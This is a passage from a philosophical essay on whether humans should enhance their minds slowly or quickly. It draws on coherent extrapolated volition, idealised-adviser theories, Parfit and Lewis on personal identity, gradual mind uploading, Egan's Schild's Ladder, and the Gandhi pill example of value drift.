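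Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where the rule belonged, and he left both views in the paper. He reasoned that if the starting procedure made large changes hard to agree on, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. So he moved his rules about influence from the starting design to a possible later order, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". They could stay in the starting design only if they did not get in the way of improving it.

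So the paper is not a plan for an AI that starts out cautious about pace, because extrapolated humanity would first have to want that caution. The AI does start with some restraint. It must not force an answer where it finds none, and it should leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have yet to make. One of the sample rules near the end of the paper still gives distant selves a veto.

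### A breathing space

A reader, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity should not simply improve itself. Yudkowsky replied that the best solution he could imagine was for the AI to provide "a breathing space to grow up" rather than run things forever. He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid, perhaps through a few background rules, and leave the rest of the work to humanity.

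He expected the AI's role to shrink without anyone setting a date. A person's decisions today already carry some weight in her extrapolated volition, though the AI may overrule them if her future self would predictably be horrified. As she gains knowledge and wisdom, her decisions should come closer to what she would want on reflection, until her direct vote can settle the matter. Awkwardly, this will give people who dislike supervision a reason to grow up as fast as possible.

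Yudkowsky also considers minds that are not yet ready to choose a direction. An AI that extrapolated a six-month-old baby's growth using only the baby's own wishes might not arrive at an adult human, because a baby has no wish to become one. The expectation that it will grow into an adult comes from its genes and its parents. He suggests that humanity might require such minds to reach an acceptable starting point before they choose. A six-year-old, for example, would first have to become an eighteen-year-old.

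This rule governs the order of events. It would allow a child to grow up in a week if the result really was an eighteen-year-old, and it sets no requirements for a forty-year-old like Ruth. Yudkowsky presents it only as something humanity might choose, and imagines later generations condemning him for wanting to overrule infants.

He speaks most plainly about speed when discussing whether people should ever be able to affect each other without consent. He used to want to rule out even the smallest such effect, but had come to think that doing so would destroy a good deal of human nature. His one piece of advice for humanity after superintelligence arrives was "Take it sloooow". He was in his mid-twenties and had become more cautious with age, and he does not derive any particular rate from this advice.

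### Acting on the answer or growing into it

Suppose a protective AI predicts that Ruth at sixty-four will love a kind of music that does not exist yet. The AI could compose this music tonight, but Ruth would not enjoy it, because she could not hear how its forty parts fit together. Knowing what a person will want does not make her able to want it. The AI could also enlarge her mind tonight, but then it would be causing the change, not just predicting it.

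The prediction is more useful when other people are in danger. Yudkowsky points out that many people can remember segregated buses, and asks which present practices will look equally bad in a few decades. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If an AI can predict that people will come to regard something as a crime, it is hard to justify making the victims wait for everyone else to mature.

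Leaving people to develop naturally is not safe either. Arbital raises the possibility that, if an AI did nothing for a thousand years, everyone might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. The desires people actually develop are not always a better guide than those they would have developed with more care.

But the predictions may not be precise enough to replace an individual's growth. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposal. That might be enough to write a law, but Ruth still wouldn't know whether she is in the majority. To predict her in detail, the AI might have to run a simulation so close to her that it was itself a person, who would then live through the fifty years without having agreed to it. Yudkowsky wants to avoid creating such people, and admits that this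 may limit or bias what the AI can predict.

Consulting the extrapolation too often is also a problem, because it needs people who have some way of reaching conclusions without it. Yudkowsky says his proposed AI would have no moral authority, and that he would still need to make his own decisions so that he could one day grow up and vote. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they may ask the AI what they would conclude and learn that they would only have asked the AI.

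*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, raises a related objection about discovery. If a machine could tell people everything they might ever work out, researchers would be solving problems that remained open only because nobody had asked it for the answers, and a Nobel Prize in economics would seem rather silly. One commenter replied that the machine could stop taking requests, or refuse to solve one problem until people had solved another. The objector would still find such problems artificial. Others did not mind, since people already enjoy games and sports with invented difficulties.

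Another reply in that discussion removes part of the conflict. The AI predicts what the grown-up Ruth would want for Ruth at forty, not what she would want for herself. People often recommend a film they don't want to see again, and someone who has finished growing up might likewise recommend growing up slowly. In that case, acting on the prediction would mean letting Ruth live through the change.

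She might also recommend the jump. The prediction could favour either gradual or rapid enhancement, so an AI's ability to make it is not in itself a reason to go faster. The case for acting on the prediction early is strongest for harms to others and for mistakes that nobody could undo, and much weaker for the music.

### The order in which someone learns things

The discussion so far has assumed that there is one grown-up Ruth to predict. Carlsmith (2021) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*, which discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He says it may matter which book the idealised version reads first, even if she eventually learns everything. As an example of how this works in ordinary life, he describes someone who meets a woman called Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts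 spending time with libertarians.

An invented example shows how much the order of experiences could matter. Suppose Ruth cares equally about other people's welfare and her own pleasure, so she gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.5. A year of nursing moves that weight halfway to 1, and a year in a pleasure machine moves it halfway to 0. If she nurses first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so she ends up leaning towards selfishness. If she starts with the machine, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she ends up leaning towards generosity.

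Now suppose she splits each year into ten equal parts and alternates them, with each part scaled so that ten in a row would have the effect of the full year. She ends at about 0.487 if she starts with nursing and 0.513 if she starts with the machine, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.026. Small, mixed steps can therefore make the result depend much less on the order. In this model, it makes no difference whether she takes them over two years or twenty.

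They do not help if an early step determines which later steps she takes. After a few weeks in the machine, for example, Ruth may never go back to the hospital. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it is part of a proper education or a kind of brainwashing, and if he reads it, he will think it was education.

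His approval afterwards would not settle the matter, Carlsmith argues, because a brainwashed reader would approve too. A commenter suggested changing in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable. But the commenter expected hard questions once people had fixed their most obvious problems, and noted that even an early step can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

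Carlsmith considers two replies to the worry about order. The paths may converge after enough reflection, although nobody has shown that they do. Or some disagreement may be tolerable, because almost none of his plausible future selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. The second reply seems safer, and it suits warnings better than commands, because Ruth's possible selves might all tell her to avoid something while disagreeing about what she should do instead.

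### Whether growth brings people together

The same difficulty arises between people. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, another forum post, argues that more extrapolation makes agreement harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each designed a universe, the others would probably regard it as hell. The post suggests finding what people agree on now and extrapolating only that.

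Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink as people learn more, because they come from factual mistakes or from impulses people would rather not have. He also argues that kindness should win out when wishes are combined, because the opposed wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This helps explain how a few shared wishes could survive among billions of people, but it does not show that those people would agree about what to do with a universe.

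A commenter on the post suggested instead asking people about particular situations they would live in, with accurate expectations of what would happen. A Marxist may have grand views about history and still not want to live in the society those views imply. Gradual growth would give people real experience of such situations, and they would have to keep living with their neighbours while they grew. Another commenter pointed out that social pressure mostly makes people behave alike, while their values converge much more slowly, if at all.

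Arbital says that the AI should leave people alone where their extrapolated wishes do not cohere. It should stop anyone from turning people into paperclips, but not choose their pizza toppings. People's extrapolated wishes about the speed of enhancement could also fail to cohere. If half of humanity would want to grow over a weekend and the other half over a thousand years, extrapolation would not supply a common speed limit, except perhaps where the fast group endangered the slow one.

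### Advice from a stranger

Even a single, predictable future self might be too different to have any authority. Carlsmith illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe cannot tell whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from something that has lost touch with everything he cares about.

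Philosophers had raised this problem long before, in debates about whether a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would advise. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an adviser may need emotions that the real person lacks. For example, someone advising a tactless woman must feel for her friends to understand how she hurts them, but the woman herself may not care. Rosati also doubted that anyone could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have a stable enough character to prefer one of them.

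Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, replied that it shows such an adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He added that her arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything. They might not apply to an adviser who knew only what the person herself was capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of her objections by counting a person's ideals among their motives, much as Yudkowsky does when he includes the people we wish we were. The tactless woman's adviser would then have some authority if the woman wished she were kinder, and perhaps none otherwise.

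*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) takes further objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994 and applies them to extrapolated volition. Ruth will have different idealised selves at forty and at sixty, and they may disagree. If she has to live a life to judge it, each life may leave her less able to judge the next. She could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but she might then judge the lives differently than she did while living them, or go mad. Finally, her idealised self might see ordinary Ruth as a healthy person sees someone with severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead.

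Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that Yudkowsky needs a way to find out roughly what people value, not a perfect definition of value. They suggest a parliament in which possible Ruths who have grown along different paths vote and bargain. No member has to live every life, so this deals with all of Sobel's objections except the last. They admit that if most paths lead to madness, Ruth could end up with a parliament whose members are mad.

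The bargaining also needs a sensible default in case talks fail. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in a version where the default is to choose a member at random as dictator. If 1% of the members want a hell that is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good, the expected value of failure for the others is 0.99 − 1, or slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand almost everything in return for a deal.

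*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the essayist Gwern, argues that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could provide. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and one commenter added that some lives may not be comparable. Gwern's argument is a good defence of using predictions as rough guidance, but it helps less with the self who thinks Ruth should die, because that self's judgement would come from bias rather than imprecision. Yudkowsky's preference for warnings would at least give such advice little force, because the advice demands something drastic from a great distance, but he had moved that rule out of the starting design.

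Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may ignore. A friend of his worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. Carlsmith finds it easiest to trust an imagined "ghost" of himself who can travel anywhere and observe everything but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost less as he imagines it building civilisations and becoming stranger.

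If people trust their more developed selves less the further ahead those selves are, gradual growth has a practical advantage. Ruth can take advice from a self one or two steps ahead, see how it turns out, and then consult the next one, though small errors could still add up. How much she trusts a later self is a separate question from how strongly the two are connected, since a person can trust a doctor without any such connection.

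### Thinking with no last step

Kaarel Hänni argues in *thinking (ever better) will continue* that thinking probably has no finished state. If so, there may be no final "grown-up" verdict to work out. He rejects the idea that humanity will reflect for 100,000 years, settle ethics, and then spend the rest of history carrying out the results. In his view, there will always be more mathematics and better ways to think, and learning to think better would be a large part of what advanced minds do and enjoy. He guesses that any end to this process is more than ten billion years away at the 2024 rate of thought.

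If he is right, somebody always has to choose where a prediction stops. Carlsmith found the same thing when he tried to specify an ideal process. He considered having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, then wondered why it should not be a hundred copies for a billion years. This is a serious problem for a theory that defines value by the final answer. It is less serious for emergency first aid, which only has to be good enough, just as the six-year-old only has to reach eighteen, not perfection.

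It also weakens the idea that a slow pace only postpones the good part of life. Ruth would still be growing if she reached forty items tomorrow, so going slowly would not mean waiting for growth to end before her life could start. She can still lose other things through the delay, including time she may not have.

In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Hänni considers people who have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Videos of their world would look like nonsense to anyone today. He says that to judge it fairly, a person might have to go through its decisions in the order people made them, become clever enough to follow the arguments, and perhaps try some of the experiences, which could take another million years. Even then, someone who did this alone would probably find the galaxy-beings' world rather empty, and would find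 other versions of himself that had developed in isolation silly too. A child who becomes a composer may feel much the same about the engineer she could have been.

This is why Hänni thinks people should probably grow up together. He expects a human future to contain many worthwhile things that nobody can yet appreciate, because people would choose and develop them as they went along. He would also prefer not to have a protective AI. He thinks people should keep becoming more capable for a very long time, perhaps forever, without building any AI more capable than individual humans, except for smarter versions of particular people. People would then keep control of their own growth, but they would have to manage emergencies, including any caused by their own enhancement, without a superintelligence.

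## Philosophical cases about remaining the same person through change

Hänni's galaxy-beings would have grown out of present-day people one step at a time over a million years. Several philosophers have argued that an unbroken chain of small changes can still lose most of what people want when they want to survive, though someone who hopes to live that long may be reassured that at no single step would she die and be replaced by a stranger.

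### Links and chains

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same desire or character trait. There can be thousands of these links or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. As a rough standard, Parfit suggested that connectedness is strong if a person has at least half as many links from one day to the next as nearly everyone actually has.

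At sixty-four, Ruth may remember nothing about being six. But she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being six. She is continuous with the six-year-old even if few direct links remain.

Parfit thinks both relations matter. He asks anyone who believes the chain is enough to imagine that, two days from now, the only experiences they remember will be tomorrow's. The chain of memory would be intact, but most people would deeply regret losing all their earlier memories. Similarly, someone could stop loving everyone she now loves without ever breaking the chain.

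More connectedness is not always better. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would lose many connections to his past self and be glad of it. So how much someone values a future self depends on what she thinks of that self as well as how closely connected she is to it.

One of Parfit's cases closely resembles a very long enhanced life. He describes people with everlasting bodies who change very slowly, but whose direct links to their own past last only about five hundred years. When one of them says that she once explored the Himalayas, her listeners can't assume that she remembers it, or that she was anything like her present self. These people are immortal in a sense, but Parfit thinks they have a reason not to regard such a long history as one undivided life.

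### A century of small losses

Small changes add up quickly. Suppose Ruth has 200 commitments, such as promises, friendships, causes and beliefs about how to live. Each has a 97% chance of surviving any given year, and the losses are independent. She replaces whatever she loses, and the new commitments fade at the same rate. The expected share of her original commitments remaining after *t* years is 0.97^*t*.

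| Years | Share of the original commitments | Number left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 194 |
| 10 | 74% | 147 |
| 24 | 48% | 96 |
| 50 | 22% | 44 |
| 100 | 4.8% | about 10 |

Any two neighbouring years match closely, but less than 5% of what she started with remains after a century. To keep half, she would need a yearly survival rate of about 99.3%. Small steps keep each year connected to the next, but they don't limit the total change.

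Real losses are not independent. Someone who loses her religion may lose fifty commitments in a month. Other commitments are very durable. Suppose each commitment in the most durable fifth of Ruth's 200 has a 99.9% chance of surviving a given year, and each of the rest has about a 96.3% chance. The average in the first year is still 97%, but after a century she has about 40 commitments left instead of 10, and 36 of them come from the durable fifth. If those include her honesty and her love for her children, she may feel that she has kept what mattered. Ordinary people also tend to give moral traits the most weight when psychologists ask them whether someone is still the same self.

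Changing slowly gains Ruth something even if she loses just as much in the end, because the loss comes later. Suppose she will have 48% of her present commitments at sixty-four either way. If she loses the others overnight at forty, she spends all 24 years at 48%. If she loses 3% of what remains each year, she averages about 71%. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, argues that it cannot be irrational to care less about a future in which fewer of one's present hopes, loves and ideals survive. On that view, Ruth at forty has a reason to prefer the slow route, unless she wants to be rid of those commitments, as a smoker wants to be rid of his craving.

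Parfit's daily standard assumes that everyone thinks at roughly the same speed. If Ruth thought 8,766 times faster than she does now, she would get through 24 years of thought in a day. At the same rate of loss per year of thought, she would have 48% of her commitments left by tomorrow, just short of his standard for strong connectedness. Measured in thinking time, she would be changing no faster than anyone else. That measure seems fairer to her, but her husband would still see her drop more than half of her commitments in a day.

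This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether Ruth agrees to the changes. The table would be the same if a hypnotist secretly removed 3% of her commitments every year. Parfit describes a narrow version of psychological continuity, in which unwanted tampering with the brain breaks the continuity of someone's character, but he thinks that what matters can have any cause. Value continuity is more demanding, because Ruth has to understand and endorse each change when it happens. A slow pace gives her time to do that, but it doesn't ensure that anybody asks her or that she can judge well.

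### Methuselah

The American philosopher David Lewis drew a more drastic conclusion from fading connections. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he imagined that the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, had a memory like ours. At a hundred he still remembers his childhood, but newer memories gradually crowd out the old ones. His opinions and character at ninety have almost vanished by 220, and those he has at 220 have almost vanished by 350. He learns not to make plans too far ahead, because he will not care about them when the time comes.

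For simplicity, Lewis supposed that the connections run out after exactly 137 years, and concluded that Methuselah would then literally be a different person. Lewis regarded a person as a series of short stages. A series counts as one person only if every stage in it has the right mental relation to every other, and no stage outside it has that relation to them all. NYU's course handout *Lewis* (2001) explains that without the second condition, somebody's Tuesdays alone would make up an extra person.

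Each of Lewis's persons in this case is therefore a 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life. If the stretches could begin only on his birthdays, there would be 833 of them, and any year in the middle of his life would belong to 137 different people. Lewis let them begin at any moment, so there are infinitely many.

This is hard to believe, since all these people would be sitting in the same chair and thinking the same thoughts. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) argues that Lewis's requirement leads to absurd conclusions. Parfit's approach avoids positing many people, because continuity can make Methuselah one person while fading connectedness reduces how much his distant future matters to him. Lewis's own comparison in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) fits that approach rather well. He likens a person to a train, the longest series of cars joined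 by a chain of couplings. The locomotive of a long train is not coupled directly to the last car, but nobody concludes that there are several trains.

Parfit also complains that Lewis turned to Methuselah because he was thinking only of cases in which survival is in doubt. Connectedness weakens in ordinary lives too, though rarely that far. Parfit and Lewis disagree about how many people there are, but they agree that Methuselah at nine hundred has almost nothing in common with himself at a hundred, even though he never changed abruptly in any one year.

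### The young Russian

Parfit also described someone who expects that his values may change and tries to stop his later self from acting on the change. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as gone and of her husband as "only his corrupted later self".

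In middle age he does ask. Someone who has been made a promise can usually release the person who made it, as long as his judgement is clear. The husband's judgement is clear, since he has taken nothing like the pill in decision theory that makes people want to commit murder. Parfit thinks the wife may still reasonably refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and, as she sees it, he is no longer there to release her.

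Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit breaks his own rules. Parfit suggests that a person can bind only his present self by a promise, but the young man is signing away land that only his later self will own. If twenty years have weakened the wife's connection to the woman who made the promise, they have also weakened her obligation to keep it. Beck adds that if the husband's change of heart counts as a death, the marriage has ended, and she is no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

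He also argues, more seriously, that the husband lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". The husband may therefore have kept some right to release her.

The speed of the change affects how strong these objections are. If the husband had lost his ideals overnight, his wife would still have been much the same woman who made the promise, and her own ageing would have been irrelevant. During a slow change, the people who are supposed to guard against it change too. But a man who has changed his mind over twenty years has had time to think, so it is harder to dismiss what he now wants.

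Ruth would face the same problem if she wrote instructions for her later selves. After a month's trial, she would still be mostly the woman who wrote them, and could reasonably feel bound by them. After 24 years, she might say that somebody else had written them. Her instructions would have the least authority when she had changed the most, which is when the Ruth who wrote them would most want them followed.

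### Whether a radically enhanced person survives

The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that nobody could have a self-interested reason to want to live for 200 years or more, because memories and plans could not link the person at the end of such a life to the person at the beginning. Bostrom answers that he can easily imagine projects that would take him several centuries, and that old people often remember their early adulthood quite well. If Glannon were right, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't make plans for their forties.

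His most useful reply is that enhancement could improve memory. Fading usually comes from how human brains work, and a better brain might keep more of its past. If an enhancement raised the yearly survival of Ruth's commitments from 97% to 99.3%, she would still have about half of them after a century instead of less than 5%. An enhanced life could then be more connected than a natural one. But someone can remember a commitment very clearly and no longer hold it, as is presumably true of the middle-aged Russian and his socialism.

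Bostrom also compares enhancement to growing up. If identity is defined loosely enough that a child survives growing up, an adult should be able to survive an enhancement that changes her no more than that. If it is defined so strictly that growing up destroys it, losing it can't be very bad, since nobody minds when this happens to children. The argument is persuasive for changes about as large as growing up, but it is little help in judging a change ten times larger. Ruth also has a worked-out set of values to lose, which a small child does not.

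The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive radical enhancement. In her central example, the change is gradual. Someone buys an internet connection for her retina, then extra circuitry for her working memory, and after several decades of small changes she is posthuman. Schneider asks whether the original person is still there to enjoy the result, since the enhancements have not enhanced her if she is gone.

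Many transhumanists would reply that a person is a pattern in the brain, and that the pattern can continue in new hardware. Schneider points out that enhancement changes the pattern. Anyone who thinks a person is a pattern therefore has to say how much it can change before the person is gone, and it isn't enough to say that each change was small. The same problem came up with the table of Ruth's commitments, but here the person's existence is at stake as well as her values.

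Transhumanists usually defend uploading and brain implants by saying that identity is only a matter of psychological or physical patterns. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) argues that if this is right, it is no longer clear why anyone should care about surviving as a posthuman, because personal survival matters only on the more intuitive view that identity is something beyond the patterns. Parfit's position partly answers this, because he thinks the links between a person and her later selves matter even if there is nothing beyond them. On his view, Ruth at forty has plenty of reason to care about Ruth at forty-five, but much less reason to care about a being ten thousand years away.

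David DeGrazia, a bioethicist, thinks philosophers often confuse two kinds of identity. One is whether somebody is literally the same individual. He believes that each of us is a human organism, so Ruth would survive even the overnight jump as long as her body stayed alive. The other is narrative identity, which is a person's sense of who she is and of her life story. Enhancement can change narrative identity, but he denies that this makes enhancement wrong. He finds that no trait he considers is off limits, including ones people might think too central to alter, such as personality, general intelligence and normal ageing.

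In one of DeGrazia's examples, a woman called Marina is not ill but wants to take Prozac to become more outgoing and confident. A critic might say that the drug would give her a false self. DeGrazia replies that people create themselves partly through their choices, and that a change can express who Marina is if she chooses it freely and is honest with herself about it. This is a good defence of chosen change, whether slow or fast, but it requires someone who is able to choose. Bostrom agrees that objections based on identity largely fail, but notes that DeGrazia mostly discusses more moderate enhancements than Bostrom does. Marina's change is moderate in that she already knows people more confident than she is, whereas Ruth knows nobody who can hold forty items in mind.

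Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world with technology advanced enough for people to reshape their own minds at will. In one story, a tycoon leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of a portable room heater, and the trustees eventually give the heater a mind. It is hard to say whether this benefits the heater, because it wanted nothing before then. Ruth already has wants, so an enhancement can go well or badly for her by her own standards. But if she could easily rewrite those wants too, her approval would count for little unless she gave it beforehand.

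### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to enhancement far beyond human limits, but not to enhancement in general. Bronstein (2010) points out in *Book review* that Agar had earlier defended parents' freedom to use reproductive technology to enhance their future children, so long as it enriched the children's life plans.

Agar warns in *Humanity's End* (2010) that the most dramatic ways of raising intelligence could kill the people who use them. His argument is about uploading and resembles Pascal's wager. If a computer copy of a brain turned out not to be conscious, someone who uploaded herself would have given up everything, while someone who declined could still have a good life with the help of ordinary medicine. The argument gives little reason to refuse an enhancement that leaves a living brain in place.

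Agar's argument about values applies more widely. In his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he warns against "transformative change" and illustrates it with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping people, who wake with all their memories but with the aliens' values. Those taken over identify completely with their new values and don't want to go back, but people who are still human have good reason to stay awake. Agar thinks people should be just as wary of a radical enhancement, even if they would approve of it afterwards.

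In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar describes what he expects people to lose, including their interest in what Jane Austen's novels can teach them about human beings and the distinctively human ways they relate to the people closest to them. Much of this presupposes human-level abilities. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, explains that "identity" can mean whatever makes someone's continued existence worthwhile to them. In that sense, Ruth could survive and still lose her identity.

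Danaher objected that Agar seemed to assume a sudden break, such as uploading a whole mind, and asked why the change couldn't be gradual and partial, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Children become adults that way, and it is good for them.

Agar gives two reasons for thinking growing up is a poor precedent. Children acquire their abilities gradually, through practice and effort, whereas an implant that took over the parts of Ruth's brain that do mathematics would make her a mathematician without either. And even if one such transition is good for people, it doesn't follow that another would be.

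A slower pace would deal with the complaint about effort, since Ruth could take one step a year and spend the year learning to use what she had gained. Changing the pace would not resolve the worry about a further transition, because that concerns where she ends up. If a mind with forty items in view would find Austen as thin as most adults find a picture book, Ruth will stop enjoying Austen whether she reaches that capacity tonight or at sixty-four.

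It is less clear that this would be a tragedy. Adults don't usually mourn their picture books, and some enjoy reading them to children. If Ruth could still use her old abilities now and then, as in Bostrom's best case for survival, she might still enjoy Austen as well as books that nobody can write yet. Some defenders of enhancement propose reaching the same radical end through moderate steps only, none of them transformative for the person who takes it. Each step would then be hard to fault by Agar's standard, but Ruth's table shows why he could still object to their combined effect.

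Close relationships are a harder case than novels. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* observes that many people think of certain relationships as part of who they are. If Ruth's love for her husband is part of what she means by "me", a life without it may not attract her, even if it looks better from outside. The same article grants that even radical changes can sometimes reveal who a person really is. Someone who leaves a marriage she entered at nineteen might well describe the change that way.

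### Replacing a brain slowly or all at once

Many people who discuss uploading think that whether a person survives can depend on whether the process is gradual. A machine might replace Ruth's neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time, while she was awake. Or surgeons might preserve her brain, scan it and build an artificial copy, destroying the original. A common view is that Ruth would survive the gradual replacement, but the second procedure would kill her and create somebody else.

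Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this view is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They introduce an intermediate case, in which artificial neurons sit beside the natural ones, learn their behaviour and take over all at once when someone flips a switch.

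That instant swap differs from the scan mainly in distance. Schneider and Joseph Corabi had objected that, in an upload, the person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that in-place replacement also involves jumps, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the one it replaces. Each jump is perhaps 10 to 100 microns, and even at 10 microns each, the jumps for 86 billion neurons add up to about 860 kilometres. If Ruth can survive that, it is hard to see why a jump of a few metres across an operating theatre should kill her. Wiley and Koene also doubt that minds have locations at all.

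The instant swap differs from slow replacement only in speed. Even over 100 days, a machine would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would require about a million per second. If speed decides whether Ruth survives, there might be a sharp limit, so that she survives at one rate but dies at a very slightly higher one. Or survival might be a matter of degree, so that two identical brains contain 80% and 30% of the original Ruth because one procedure took longer. Wiley and Koene find both ideas implausible, and note that nobody could detect the difference by examining the finished brain. They conclude that Ruth survives either all three procedures or none, and they favour the view that she survives all three.

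Their appeal to detection goes a little too far. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from, and a person's identity might also depend on history. But anyone who holds this view still has to explain why Ruth survives a change that takes 100 days but not one that takes a second. Parfit's degrees of connectedness don't help, because the finished brains have the same memories, intentions and character. I think the argument is a good one against the idea that slowness itself keeps a person in existence.

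This argument doesn't rule out other reasons for going slowly. Wiley and Koene deliberately set aside practical questions, including whether replacement above a certain speed would damage how the brain works, which might settle the matter for a real patient. They also assume that every route ends in the same brain, which will rarely be true of enhancement. Over 24 annual steps, Ruth would read, quarrel, bring up her children and change her mind about what to do next, so the woman at the end would not be the one who would have woken up after the overnight jump.

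Suppose, though, that a protective AI could make the fast route produce the same result as the slow one. Tonight it builds the exact brain Ruth would have had at sixty-four, including memories of the years in between. If Wiley and Koene are right, the woman with that brain has as good a claim to be Ruth as the woman who took the slow route. But her memories of those years are false. Her husband shares none of them, and nobody made the 24 decisions she remembers making. Someone who prefers the slow route can point to those losses without claiming that rapid change would kill Ruth.

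### Carrying an arrow across a curved surface

Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) uses geometry to describe how someone might stay true to himself while changing. A boy who can expect to live for thousands of years worries that he will turn into somebody else. His father shows him how to carry an arrow across a curved surface. No fixed grid defines which direction counts as "the same" there, so the boy can only keep the arrow at each new point parallel to the arrow at the last one.

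The method, which has the same name as the book, moves an arrow from A to a nearby point B using two lines. The first runs from the arrow's tip to B. The second starts at A, passes through the midpoint of the first, and continues for the same distance again. It ends at the tip of the new arrow, which starts at B. Repeating this carries the arrow along the whole path, and shorter steps make the method more accurate.

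The father gives similar advice about living. The boy will never stop changing, but each day he can draw on who he has been and what he has newly seen to choose honestly who to be next. This adds to Parfit's chain the requirement that the boy make the links himself. Someone whose values wear away may have just as many links from one day to the next, but he has not chosen any of them.

The route still matters. Two travellers set out from the same point on the equator, each with an arrow pointing north. One walks straight to the North Pole. The other walks a quarter of the way round the equator, keeping his arrow pointing north, and then walks to the pole. Neither turns his arrow, but when they meet, the arrows are at right angles.

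In the earlier example of the nursing job and the pleasure machine, smaller and better-mixed steps brought the two outcomes closer together, but they don't here. Shorter steps make each traveller follow his own route more closely, but the disagreement comes from the area between the routes. Two versions of Ruth could each make small, honest choices that they fully endorsed, without making a mistake, and still end up disagreeing about nearly everything.

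The travellers' arrows would have differed less if their routes had been closer together. If the second traveller had gone only 10 degrees along the equator before turning north, the difference would have been 10 degrees instead of 90. Egan's father warns his son not to expect other people to share his inner compass unless they started beside him and climbed beside him all the way. So if Ruth wants to keep caring about the same things as her husband, how fast she changes may matter less than whether he changes with her.

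## Decision theory and formal models of minds that change their own goals

Egan's boy tries to choose honestly at every step. Someone can do that and still end up, through choices that each look reasonable, with an outcome he would have refused at the start. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) explains how with a story about Gandhi.

### Gandhi and the pills

Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they would. They then offer him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He takes it, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and the money could save lives. Then they offer him another million to take another pill.

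Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills, because at 95% he can still be sure of acting as a pacifist. But the 95% Gandhi will decide whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. If each version of Gandhi accepts becoming five points more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he becomes a murderer.

Gandhi need not make any mistake in his reasoning, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose he thinks that losing *d* points of reluctance, from whatever his current level is, is as bad as losing *d*²/10 million dollars. Taking *d* pills is then worth (*d* − *d*²/10) million dollars to him, which is highest at five pills.

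| Pills taken so far | Total value to the original Gandhi | Value of the next pill to the original Gandhi | Value of the next pill to the Gandhi who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| 20 | −20 | −3.1 | +0.9 |
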